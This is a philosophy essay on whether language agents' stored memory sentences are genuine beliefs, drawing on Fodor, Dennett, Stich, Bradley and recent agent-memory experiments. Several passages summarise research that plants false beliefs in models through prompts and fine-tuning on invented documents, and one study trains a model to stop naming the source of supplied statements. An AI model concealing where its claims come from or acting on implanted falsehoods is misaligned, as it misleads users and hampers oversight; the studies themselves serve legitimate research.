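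Goldstein and Levinstein, discussing language models on their own, warn that even if a model's internal representations can be true or false, on Fodor's view a belief must also play the right role in a larger system and generally cannot be separated from desires altogether. A scaffold helps meet this requirement by putting a goal and a relevant fact into the same prompt, but it can't guarantee that the model will combine them.

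### Is English the agent's language of thought?

A belief could meet Fodor's three conditions without being structured like a sentence, so the further claim that agents think in English faces a stricter test. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) surveys evidence from several branches of psychology and concludes that a language of thought is one of the formats in which minds represent things. It identifies such a language by six properties. The table applies these to two sentences that might be in a Smallville agent's memory stream, "Isabella invited Maria" and "Maria did not reply".

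| Property | What it involves | In the file alone | When the model reads the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts represent separate things | Yes, "Isabella" and "Maria" are separate words | Uncertain, because the model mixes information from different words |
| Predicate–argument structure | Some parts say something about what other parts refer to | Only as English grammar, which nothing in the file applies | Yes, if the output reflects who did what |
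| Role-filler independence | The same part can fill different roles | Yes as text, since "Maria invited Isabella" uses the same words | Yes, if the model can handle the names in either role |
| Logical operators | Elements that work as "not", "and", "or" or "if" | The word "not" is there, but it negates nothing by itself | Yes, if "not" changes the conclusions in the right way |
| Inferential promiscuity | The representation is available for inferences on many subjects | No | Yes, within the limits of retrieval |
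| Abstract conceptual content | It represents things as such, rather than how they look or sound | Only as English words that people understand | Depends on what the model represents |

The file does best on the structural properties of a representation. A postcard would do equally well on those, because any English sentence has separate words and a grammar. But the language of thought hypothesis is also about processes. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* describes it as the view that mechanical rules manipulate the inner symbols, and that the logical relations between inner sentences explain how a person gets from one thought to the next.

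The scaffold's own operations depend little on logical relations. "Isabella invited Maria" and "Maria invited Isabella" describe different events, but they share all their words and their topic, so their embeddings will probably be close together. The scaffold can retrieve either one without any step that depends on who invited whom. Grammar starts to affect the agent's behaviour when the model processes the retrieved text.

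The words of a stored sentence are plainly discrete constituents in the file, but they may become less so when the model reads them, because it mixes information from different tokens. How much of their separateness survives is an open question.

The file falls furthest short on inferential promiscuity. Suppose Dana's agent has stored "Dana is allergic to shellfish" and "The Anchor serves only shellfish." The file never gains a sentence saying that Dana shouldn't eat at the Anchor. The model can draw that conclusion only if both sentences are in its context window. Retrieval by similarity makes this likely when the sentences are about related subjects, as here, but less likely when the subjects are distant. For example, Dana's allergy might matter to a choice between two hand creams if one contains crab shell extract, but a search for text about hand cream could easily miss the sentence about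 her allergy.

The agent's stored representations are certainly in a language, but whether it is a language *of thought* depends almost entirely on what happens when the model reads them. It is also unclear how much the comparison with humans should count. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) replies to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues that three of the properties (discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators) lead to predictions that fit human cognition poorly. If that is right, a stored English sentence is more language-like than human thought, and its neat structure is no reason to classify it with human beliefs. An agent could also have beliefs without those properties.

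### The trouble with names

A more basic worry is that when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call the stored sentences beliefs and desires, they mistake a description of a program for a discovery about it.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and so assumed what they had yet to show. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND may convince many people, including himself, that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, later explained to its readers.

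We can try McDermott's test on Smallville by calling the memory store G0034. G0034 is a list of English sentences with times attached. The scaffold adds a sentence when something happens near the character. Before the character acts, the scaffold uses a formula to select some of the sentences and gives them to a language model, whose output determines what the character does. Even without the flattering name, this description contains a good deal of the functional role of belief, because events near the character cause entries and the entries influence action. But it includes nothing about removing a sentence when a later one contradicts it. Part of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument therefore survives the test, which is more than McDermott's warning alone would suggest.

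A label in the context window can change what a language agent does, unlike the names in McDermott's examples. If the scaffold puts a list of sentences under the heading "What you believe", the model may rely on them more than it would under the heading "Rumours". The label could then help give the sentences the role of beliefs, but the evidence for that role would still be the change in the agent's behaviour.

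### Programs with explicit beliefs

Engineers were building programs with components labelled "beliefs" long before language agents existed. The designer of a *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) program writes separate sets of beliefs, goals and plans, and each plan specifies what to do given certain beliefs and goals. This structure comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human planning. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) lists several programming languages for writing BDI programs, including AgentSpeak, Jason and GOAL.

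Dennis and colleagues use these explicit beliefs to check software for satellites, search-and-rescue robots and a car's cruise control. Proving that nothing bad will ever happen (□¬bad) would require a model of the whole outside world, so they prove something weaker (□**B**¬bad), which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. If a sensor is wrong, the belief may be false, but engineers can still prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, and such proofs are useful whether or not the agent has a mind.

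Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar distinction in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They argue that language agents are easier to understand and direct because they store goals and information in readable sentences. They add in a footnote that this argument does not depend on whether the agents have genuine mental states or merely behave as though they do. They are also sympathetic to the stronger view that the agents do have such states, but that view needs its own defence.

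BDI programs make that defence harder. A formula in a program's set of beliefs can be true or false under the designer's interpretation, and it influences what the program does. The designer also wrote the program to follow a simple version of the commonsense rule that connects beliefs and goals with action. If this were enough for belief, engineers would have built believers decades ago with fairly simple software. Some philosophers would accept that. Anyone who credits Smallville's agents with beliefs but not the cruise control has to say that the commonsense generalisations apply far more widely to Smallville's agents. That seems true, since a Smallville agent can talk about almost anything in its memory, but this breadth comes from the language model rather than from the way the sentences are stored.

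The older programs are closer to believers in one respect. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes a component called the *belief revision function*, which checks that new information doesn't logically conflict with what the agent already believes. If Dana's agent had this function, then on Monday it would have had to resolve the conflict between ten o'clock and three o'clock, and Tuesday's search could not have found an outdated time. Smallville's scaffold has no such function, so contradictory sentences about the refrigerator can both stay in the stream.

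Agiollo and Omicini nonetheless say that language agents' textual descriptions of the world map easily onto a BDI program's set of beliefs. The mapping is reasonable for classifying software, but taken as a claim about what an agent believes, it implies that the Smallville agent believes both that the refrigerator is empty and that it is full. Since every entry carries a time, the memory stream is more naturally read as a log of what the agent observed, from which the model has to infer the current state of things. On that reading, "The refrigerator was empty at nine" could be a belief, but the belief about the refrigerator's present state need not be in the file.

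### A list that stores the opposite

When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their safety argument on an online forum, one reader objected to the claim that an agent's architecture enforces the functional roles of its stored beliefs and desires. The reader's example was a modified version of BabyAGI, an early language agent that works through a list of tasks. This version negates each task before storing it, then negates it again before giving it to the model. If the task is "Write a poem about existential risk", the list contains "Do not write a poem about existential risk", but the model receives the original instruction and writes the poem.

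In symbols, the program stores s(T) = ¬T for each task T, and reads a stored entry x as r(x) = ¬x. The model therefore receives r(s(T)) = ¬¬T, which is T. The agent behaves just as it did before the modification, but every line in its file is the opposite of what it is about to do. The reader concluded that stored data can take the form of English words without meaning what those words mean, but granted that most of the time it probably does mean that.

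Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that each agent's architecture supplies a translation from its stored sentences to their meanings, and that they had never supposed every architecture gives stored text its role in the same way. In the modified BabyAGI, the stored sentence "Do not write a poem" corresponds to a plan not to not write a poem, that is, to write one. Someone who knows the program can work this out, which they regard as enough to make the agent interpretable.

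This answer defends representationalism well, and it agrees with the belief-box picture, in which an entry's role matters rather than its wording. But it loses some of the original argument's appeal. Premise 2 seemed obvious because the stored text was English, and English sentences are true or false. Now the English meaning is only a first guess at what an entry represents, correct when the translation changes nothing. The modified agent's language of thought is a code with English vocabulary in which "do not write" means "write", so a person who read the file without seeing the program would think the agent planned the opposite of what it does plan.

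The answer also assumes that there is a translation to recover. There would be none if a program reversed half of its tasks at random when it stored them and kept no record of which ones. The stored sentence "Do not write a poem" could then have come from an instruction to write a poem or from an instruction not to. No function would lead from the sentence back to the task, and it would be odd to call the sentence the agent's plan. So an agent's file could be full of fluent English and represent nothing in particular about what the agent will do.

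In the forum example, ordinary code does the reversing, and a programmer can read it. The model might do something similar if, for example, its training has led it to treat notes marked "provisional" as settled facts. The scaffold's code would not show this. To discover it, a researcher would have to compare the agent's behaviour with and without the marking, or examine the model's activations. The architecture that supplies the translation therefore has to include the weights, which nobody can simply read, and this weakens the claim that the agent's beliefs are open to inspection.

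### Does John Lin believe he is married?

Adam Bradley, a philosopher at Lingnan University, disputes premise 4. In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025), he argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give reason to doubt that they have the mental states relevant to wellbeing. According to *A Critical Examination of AI Wellbeing Claims in Language Agents*, a summary of the article by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, Bradley objects that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case is too brief to show that Smallville's agents meet Fodor's third condition. One of his examples is John Lin, the pharmacy shopkeeper, whose memory stream implies that he is married.

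A man who believes he is married does more than answer "yes" when asked. He talks to his wife like someone he has known for years, considers her plans when he makes his own, and would be alarmed if she didn't come home. According to OwnYourAI, Bradley finds the agents' dialogue stilted and their version of married life simplistic, and doubts that John's odd behaviour supports the claim that he believes he has a wife. Park and colleagues also noticed the stiffness, reporting that John's wife Mei often began their conversations with a formal greeting and ended them by telling him that it had been good talking to him as always.

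Only some of the odd behaviour in Smallville counts against premise 4. Yuriko wrongly claimed that her neighbour wrote *Wealth of Nations*, but commonsense psychology allows for false beliefs. Some guests expressed interest in Isabella's party and then stayed away, as people sometimes do. Mei's formality with her husband is harder to explain in this way. Both of their memory stores contain the information that they live together, but the sentence in hers doesn't affect how she speaks in the way the corresponding belief would affect how a person speaks.

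Bradley thinks a simpler explanation is that John Lin is a fictional character. A reader can predict much of what a shopkeeper in a novel will do from what the book says about him, although the shopkeeper doesn't exist and so has no beliefs. On this hypothesis, the model uses the text in the memory stream as notes for a story, and the Lins greet each other like strangers because the model has written a generic polite couple. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Reality Requirement is meant to separate real believers from fictional ones, but Bradley also criticises this condition.

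Someone might defend the agents by saying that the game lets them do very little, so perhaps John is as married as anyone can be in a town of that kind. OwnYourAI reports that Bradley doubts this helps, because some things, such as parties, may exist only where the people involved already have mental states. This doubt affects the main evidence for premise 4. If a gathering is a party only when the guests want or intend something by coming, then nobody can first establish that Isabella's agent organised a party and then infer that it had beliefs and desires. The neutral description would be that the model generated invitations and five characters later moved to the café.

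How far the objection applies beyond Smallville depends on what caused the odd behaviour. Mei's formality probably comes from GPT-3.5 and how its makers trained it, and later models write far more natural conversation. Dana's 9:20 taxi came from a retrieval failure, and a better model using the same search could receive the same outdated line. Simulating more agents would not settle the matter either. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* describes Project Sid, in which Robert Yang's company Altera simulated 1,000 agents that combined language models with a modular control system, and striking collective behaviour emerged. A group can behave in an organised way even if its members' stored memories fit poorly with how they act, so premise 4 has to be tested one agent at a time.

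The test may also have to be applied to one sentence at a time. "I am married" has consequences for almost everything a person says and does at home. A programming agent's note about which command runs a project's tests has very few. The agent should use that command, give it when someone asks, and correct the note when the command stops working. An agent of 2026 can do all of this, so Bradley's complaint about stilted behaviour hardly applies. His other main argument still does, which is that a giant lookup table in place of the language model could produce the same behaviour without believing anything.

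Better models will make the behaviour of characters like John Lin fit commonsense psychology more closely, which will strengthen the case for premise 4. But they will do little to rule out Bradley's alternative, because a model that can portray John and Mei's marriage convincingly is also better at writing fiction.

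## Do agents use stored sentences as people use beliefs?

Fodor's third condition is that the commonsense generalisations about belief are largely true of an agent's stored sentences. At least five of these generalisations seem to matter for testing this, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on each.

### Five things a belief does

| Part of the role | Sydney's belief that there is beer in the fridge | What to look for in an agent |
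|---|---|---|
| Availability | It comes to mind whenever beer matters | The sentence reaches the model whenever it bears on the task |
| Combination | Together with the belief that her guests want beer, it leads her to conclude that she needn't go to the shop | The agent draws conclusions from the sentence and any other stored sentence |
| Unannounced guidance | She walks to the fridge without first saying how she knows about the beer | The agent acts on the sentence without citing it as something in its notes |
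| Revision | She starts to doubt it when she hears that her flatmates had a party last night | The agent changes or drops the sentence when new evidence counts against it |
| Displacement | Once she believes the fridge is empty, the old belief stops sending her there | A newer sentence stops the one it contradicts from affecting the agent |

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich used the second part to separate beliefs from other information in a person's head. Suppose a speaker's brain stores a rule of English grammar and applies it whenever she talks. She then learns that if English has this rule, Noam Chomsky's theory is wrong. She won't conclude that the theory is wrong, because her reasoning has no access to the stored rule. If she *believed* that English had the rule, she would draw that conclusion. Stich called states like the stored rule *inferentially isolated*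 from her beliefs. A sentence in an agent's file would be isolated in the same way if it affected one kind of task but the agent never used it to reason about anything else.

Stich's later chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983), describes a case that is more troubling for stored sentences. Mrs. T, who had worked for his family, gradually lost her memory in old age. Near the end she could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but not what an assassination was, or whether McKinley was alive or dead. Stich asks us to imagine that the sentence about McKinley survived in her head and kept all its causal powers, so that it would have combined with her other beliefs in the usual way if she had regained them. Almost everyone he asked still said that she no longer believed McKinley was assassinated.

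If they were right, a stored sentence needs other beliefs around it, as well as the right potential effects, to count as a belief. An agent's file alone provides about as little context as Mrs. T's memory. Dana's file records that she is allergic to shellfish but doesn't explain what an allergy is. The language model supplies the rest when it processes the sentence, so the file can avoid the problem with Mrs. T's memory only in combination with a model.

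Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), where he imagined a surgeon who could write sentences into a brain. The surgeon gives Tom the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." When a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, he mentions the brother. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may catch himself and say that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thought the surgeon had failed to give Tom a new belief in either case. On this view, adding a line to an agent's file creates a belief only if the rest of the system incorporates it.

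Dennett also pointed out that people believe far more than a brain could store sentence by sentence. Sydney believes that her fridge contains fewer than a thousand bottles, though she has never thought about it. Philosophers call this a *tacit* belief, one that she doesn't store but could easily derive from what she does store. The stored-sentence account of agents needs the same allowance. Dana's agent has no line stating that her meeting is not at midnight, but the model can easily derive this from the line that gives the time as three o'clock. The derivation has to be easy, because otherwise anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem. An agent's tacit beliefs therefore depend on which conclusions its model can easily draw, and an agent with the same file and a better model would have more of them.

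### Common sense or cognitive science?

The five parts come from common sense. Psychofunctionalists think that common sense gives only a first guess at the role of belief, and that the science of the mind has to fill it in. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend such a view in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). They hold that believing is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that psychologists discover which relation by studying how people acquire, store and change such representations. On this view, belief is like gold, which people could pick out long before chemists found out what it was.

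Psychologists have found some features of belief that are not on the commonsense list. For example, people who notice that they have acted against one of their beliefs often change the belief to relieve the discomfort. If this is part of what makes a state a belief, an agent would need something similar, and nothing in a Smallville agent's scaffold provides it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore concede that a psychofunctionalist may refuse to credit language agents with beliefs. They add in a footnote that some philosophers count this strictness against the theory. Ned Block called it "chauvinism", because the theory might imply that aliens who argue and plan as we do lack beliefs if their minds work very differently inside.

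The damage done by the concession depends on how much detail the psychofunctionalist includes in the role. If the role includes discomfort at one's own inconsistency, today's agents probably fail, and so might Block's aliens. If it includes only broad facts about how beliefs combine and change, the experiments below bear directly on whether agents fill it. On the common-sense approach, forgetting and muddle are exceptions to the rules of belief, but for a psychofunctionalist some of these failings are part of the role. An agent that updated its whole file perfectly after every message would reason better than any human, but it would be less like a human believer in that respect.

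### Do the sentences reach the model and combine?

Any agent that searches its file has only some of its stored sentences available at a given moment, as Dana's 9:20 taxi showed. People have a similar problem when they can't recall a name, and a better cue often brings it back. But few people with a severe allergy forget it when the conversation turns to hand cream, whereas an agent's search could easily miss the sentence that records the allergy.

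Retrieving stored sentences by search also makes them harder to combine. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) included questions that need more than one stored fact, such as where a certain person's spouse died. The sentence about the spouse's death might not mention the person in the question, so a search for that person's name may miss it. They also tested whether agents could learn new skills and drop outdated facts, and none of the memory agents they tried did well at everything.

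A sentence combines much more freely once it is in the context window. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model treat 24 false statements as true. The statements ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. In one condition, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective. In another, they trained Llama further on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the false statement for granted. They then gave Llama tasks to which the statement was only indirectly relevant.

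One of the false statements was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that merely repeated this would still write 350°F into the software for a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues also asked for rough estimates that the statement affects only indirectly, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which would rise because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Both the prompted model and the model with further training used the false statements in their work at a high rate, apart from the most absurd ones, whereas Stich's speaker could not use her stored rule of grammar in this way.

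This is good evidence of combination, but not of how the model does it. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's strict account of inference, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, a step from one thought to another counts as a basic inference only if it takes sentence-like representations as input and follows a logical rule that applies whatever they are about. The bakery estimates could come from such a rule, or from learned associations between heat, ovens and repairs. For the commonsense role, it is enough that the conclusions fit the sentence. By that standard, combination is present inside the context window but only partial across the file as a whole.

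### Do agents simply act on what they have stored?

Stored text guides action, sometimes too strongly. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store a record of each task and what they did, then retrieve the most similar records as examples for the next task. The agents mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled its earlier output, including any mistakes.

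One of the agents wrote code to answer doctors' questions about patient records. With a fixed memory of 100 good examples, it answered 16.9% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 13.0% when the scaffold added every attempt to the memory, and rose to 38.9% when the scaffold added only correct attempts. Under the same three conditions, a driving agent's success rates were 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%. The third agent, which classified attacks on computer networks, scored between 60% and 63% whatever the scaffold stored.

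These records guide action, but not quite as beliefs do. A person who remembers taking a wrong turn last week doesn't usually take it again, because she also remembers that it was wrong. Each of the agents' records contained a task and a response, but not whether the response had worked. A record could therefore be accurate and still lead the agent to repeat a mistake, which makes it more like a habit than a mistaken belief.

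General rules are better candidates for beliefs, since a rule such as "the key is always in the drawer" can be false. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) let agents draw rules from their past attempts over ten rounds of practice, then tested them on new tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text game of science experiments, an agent running on Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 20.0% of the tasks with only its past attempts in memory, and in 7.2% when it also had the rules. It did best, at 30.6%, when it worked out fresh advice for each task and discarded it afterwards. With the stronger Gemma 4 31B model, the rules were harmless or useful. The success rates were 51.7% with past attempts alone, 56.3% with the rules added, and 54.1% with fresh advice.

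A mistaken rule can also come back after it is deleted. When the agent acts on the rule, the scaffold saves a record of what it did, and the agent may later infer the same rule from that record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this cycle, although associations alone don't establish it. People do something similar when they give up a belief but keep the conclusions they drew from it.

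### Does an agent say "according to my notes"?

When Sydney fetches a beer, she doesn't normally say first that someone told her about the fridge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured how often a model acts on a supplied statement without mentioning where it came from. They put a false statement inside a marked field in the instructions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one case, they stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and asked the model to plan a trip to the Canadian capital. A response counted as a success only if it followed the false statement and neither the answer nor the written reasoning cited the field as its source.

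On simple questions, the ordinary model succeeded in 9% of its responses. A separate comparison shows why the rate was so low. In that comparison, the model usually rejected the false statement, following it in 30% of its responses, and it usually named the source when it did. It followed the statement without naming the source in only 8% of its responses.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false statements, each document preceded by its own statement in the same field. With 100 statements in training, the success rate on statements the model had never seen rose to 65%, and with 10,000 it rose to 86%. A model can evidently learn to use whatever is in a certain field as if it were common knowledge. A further round of training penalised any mention of the field, which made the model cite it even less often. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training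 might have taught the model to omit the source without changing how it treated the statement.

Naming a source is weak evidence against belief, however. If Dana's assistant were human and said "Your calendar has it at three", nobody would doubt that he believed it. The trained models had most trouble with invented events dated after their original training, because they kept attributing these to the supplied text. Dana's meeting also falls after that training, and people naturally give a source for facts like the time of a meeting. The rate at which the ordinary model rejected the statement is stronger evidence, but any sensible person would also reject the claim that New York is in the Himalayas.

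The same problem affects tests of how firmly a model holds to a supplied statement. Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against each false statement over four turns. Models with a statement only in the prompt often abandoned it, while models that had learned it through further training usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Instructing the models to rely on common sense had a similar effect. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models did not genuinely believe the statements.

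The prompted model behaves rather like Dennett's Tom, who mentions his brother and then takes it back under questioning. But the model's opponent was right, and the revision part of the role requires giving up a false statement in the face of good arguments. A model that defends 450°F to the end does worse at revision. The contrast shows that trained-in statements are more deeply connected with the rest of what the model has learned. It doesn't show that the model would as easily give up a *true* sentence in its prompt that nothing in its training contradicts.

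A plainer failure of guidance is to have the right information and act against it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid at every step. The researchers estimated from the model's activations what it represented about its situation, written q, and from its past choices how much it valued each position, written g. They then calculated

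R = maxₐ′ E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))],

where T(s, a) is the position that move a leads to from situation s, and E_q is the average over the situations that q allows. R is zero when the model makes the best move by its own lights, and it grows as other moves look better.

Over 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.467 when the model had to move before writing any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose it. These reports came from separate runs, so the correct answer may not have been active when the model chose its move. The estimate of what the model valued was also rough. After reasoning, it predicted only 45.2% of new moves, when guessing among four would get 25%, so some of the measured gap may be error in the estimate. Still, the model seems to fill this part of the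 role only partially. People have similar lapses, such as reaching for the old cupboard a week after moving the cups.

### Do agents revise what they have stored?

New evidence often undermines an old belief without mentioning it. In *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day, and months later says he broke his leg yesterday. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but a sensible assistant would stop recommending bike routes. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios like this and placed the two relevant conversations from each in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

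Each scenario had three tests. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycled to work. The second was a misleading request that assumed the old fact was still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike he rides every day. The third was an ordinary request, such as one for a weekly commuting plan, that a good assistant could handle only by applying the new information unprompted. The best system scored 55.2% overall. The systems tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which newer models have since overtaken. Systems often retrieved the new evidence but failed to act on it, and they often accepted the outdated assumption in a misleading request.

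People would get some of these scenarios wrong too. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions a scorpion in his boot and constant dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that he has moved away. A friend might think he was on holiday. People also often go along with a false assumption, especially when the question is about something else. But a friend who had heard about the broken leg would be unlikely to plan a week of cycling for him, so the benchmark does include failures unlike ordinary human lapses.

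A file with a separate entry for each fact makes this sort of revision difficult, because someone or something has to work out which entries a new fact affects. *PACMI* (2026), a design for managing outdated memories, gives the example of restaurant suggestions and commuting assumptions that need rechecking when a related fact changes. It keeps the old entries as historical records, since "he cycled to work in March" remains true after the accident.

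*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that keep a single summary instead of separate entries. The agents play games such as Mastermind, in which a player works out a secret code from clues. After each move, the model receives its previous summary, its last move and the result, and writes a new summary of everything it has learned. It then chooses its next move using only the game's instructions and that summary. The summary is always in the context window, so the model can't fail to retrieve it, and each version replaces the one before. If any stored text has the role of belief, this summary is a strong candidate.

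When agents relied on summaries instead of the whole history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the game. The summaries contained omissions and errors, and the errors carried over into later summaries. One summary wrongly ruled out codes with repeated digits, and others contained false records of earlier moves. Models corrected themselves when a later clue contradicted the summary, but often after wasting too many turns. Further training that rewarded accurate summaries shrank the gap from 21% to 8% on a programming task and eliminated it on a game of numerical deduction.

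An agent that corrects its summary when a clue contradicts it is revising on evidence, though it makes mistakes much like those of a person playing Mastermind without notes. Agents that keep separate entries revise less reliably.

Agents can also change their positions too easily. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas, safety questions and political issues, then asked again after a long debate or a lot of reading. They also tested behaviour, for example whether a model that had supported veganism would pick a vegan restaurant. The percentages below show how often the models' positions changed.

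| Model | Stated view, after debate | Behaviour, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

The debates covered moral and safety questions while the reading covered politics, so differences between the two halves of the table can't be attributed simply to talking versus reading. In debate, the models' statements and actions changed by quite different amounts, most clearly for Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. Geng and colleagues note that people's statements and actions can also differ from their beliefs.

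A person who changes their mind after ten rounds of argument may still have had a belief to begin with. GPT-5's change of opinion is less human because it lasts only as long as the text that produced it. A new session brings back the original opinion, and two simultaneous sessions can produce opposite views. Millière and Buckner report that instability across prompts is a standing objection to crediting language models with beliefs. A memory store could reduce this instability if the scaffold saved the new opinion and supplied it in later sessions.

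### Does a new sentence displace the one it contradicts?

Suppose the search works and the model receives both lines about Dana's meeting, the old one saying ten o'clock and the new one saying three. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this situation with 74 questions from Hu and colleagues' dataset for studying outdated facts. An early statement might say that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one that Thomas Kyd did. The researchers told the model to use only the numbered statements and to treat a higher-numbered statement as replacing a lower-numbered one.

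In one condition, the model received the latest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, so the amount of text stayed about the same.

| Model | Latest statement and three unrelated ones | Latest, outdated and two unrelated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Each of the 50 new errors was the outdated answer. In a related test, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the latest statement.

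However, the outdated answers were often the true ones. Beaumarchais did write *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the models had presumably learned that in training. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be failing to replace an old sentence with a new one, or it may be relying on its training. *CMI-Mem* (2026) raises the same problem about scores on this kind of test, since the answering model may detect a conflict and override the retrieved memory. A person who found a note in her diary saying that Kyd wrote the play would probably disregard it too. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with unfamiliar names, which would separate the two explanations. A model's training gives it no reason to favour ten o'clock for Dana's meeting, so her agent might do better than these figures suggest.

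People often fail to discard old beliefs. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction.

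People can also hold contradictory beliefs for years. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each belief guided him on different occasions, and he didn't notice the conflict because he never brought all three together. A Smallville agent with two contradictory sentences about the refrigerator in its memory stream is in a similar position as long as the scaffold retrieves only one of them. Contradictions between entries in a file therefore don't prove that the entries aren't beliefs.

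The errors that Poikarayil and colleagues found are harder to excuse in this way. The smaller model was given only four short statements, two of which directly conflicted, and instructions for choosing between those two. Lewis would have seen his mistake at once if someone had written his three beliefs on a card. The larger model made far fewer errors, so at this point displacement is partial and seems to improve as models do.

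In the file itself, a new entry does not displace a conflicting old one unless the designers build this in, as they did in Anthropic's memory tool. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts in the time between tasks, which it calls "dreaming". In one test case, the file contained two conflicting answers to a question about a cartoon, and the model gave the earlier one, *Rurouni Kenshin*, which was also true in the real world. During dreaming, a language model compared the two entries and chose the later one, and the program moved the earlier one to an archive. When asked again, the model answered *The Fairly OddParents*, as the test required.

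The program can replace one sentence with another, but it relies on the language model to recognise that the two conflict. That is fairly easy when they give different times for Dana's meeting. When one mentions a bicycle and the other a broken leg, the model has to use a good deal of knowledge that neither sentence contains.

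## What must the language model itself contribute?

A stored sentence resembles a belief largely because the language model combines it with other sentences, applies it to a task and detects conflicts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument doesn't depend on how the model does these things, as long as it returns suitable text. Bradley thinks this is a serious gap, because something that believes nothing might return the same text.

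### The lookup table

OwnYourAI summarises his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Smallville's scaffold treats the language model as a black box that takes in text and returns text.
2. A giant lookup table could return the same text for every input, and the agent would then behave exactly as before.
3. An agent run by a lookup table has no beliefs or desires.
4. So the agent's behaviour doesn't establish that it has beliefs, unless there is an independent reason to think that language models differ from lookup tables in the relevant way.

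The argument threatens the appeal to Fodor's three conditions as well as the evidence from behaviour. If a table ran the character John Lin, his memory stream would contain the same sentences, and they would still be true or false. They would still have effects, since a different sentence would lead to a different entry in the table. The commonsense generalisations would fit them as well as before. The table-run agent would therefore meet the three conditions as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply them, so if step 3 is correct, those conditions aren't enough for belief.

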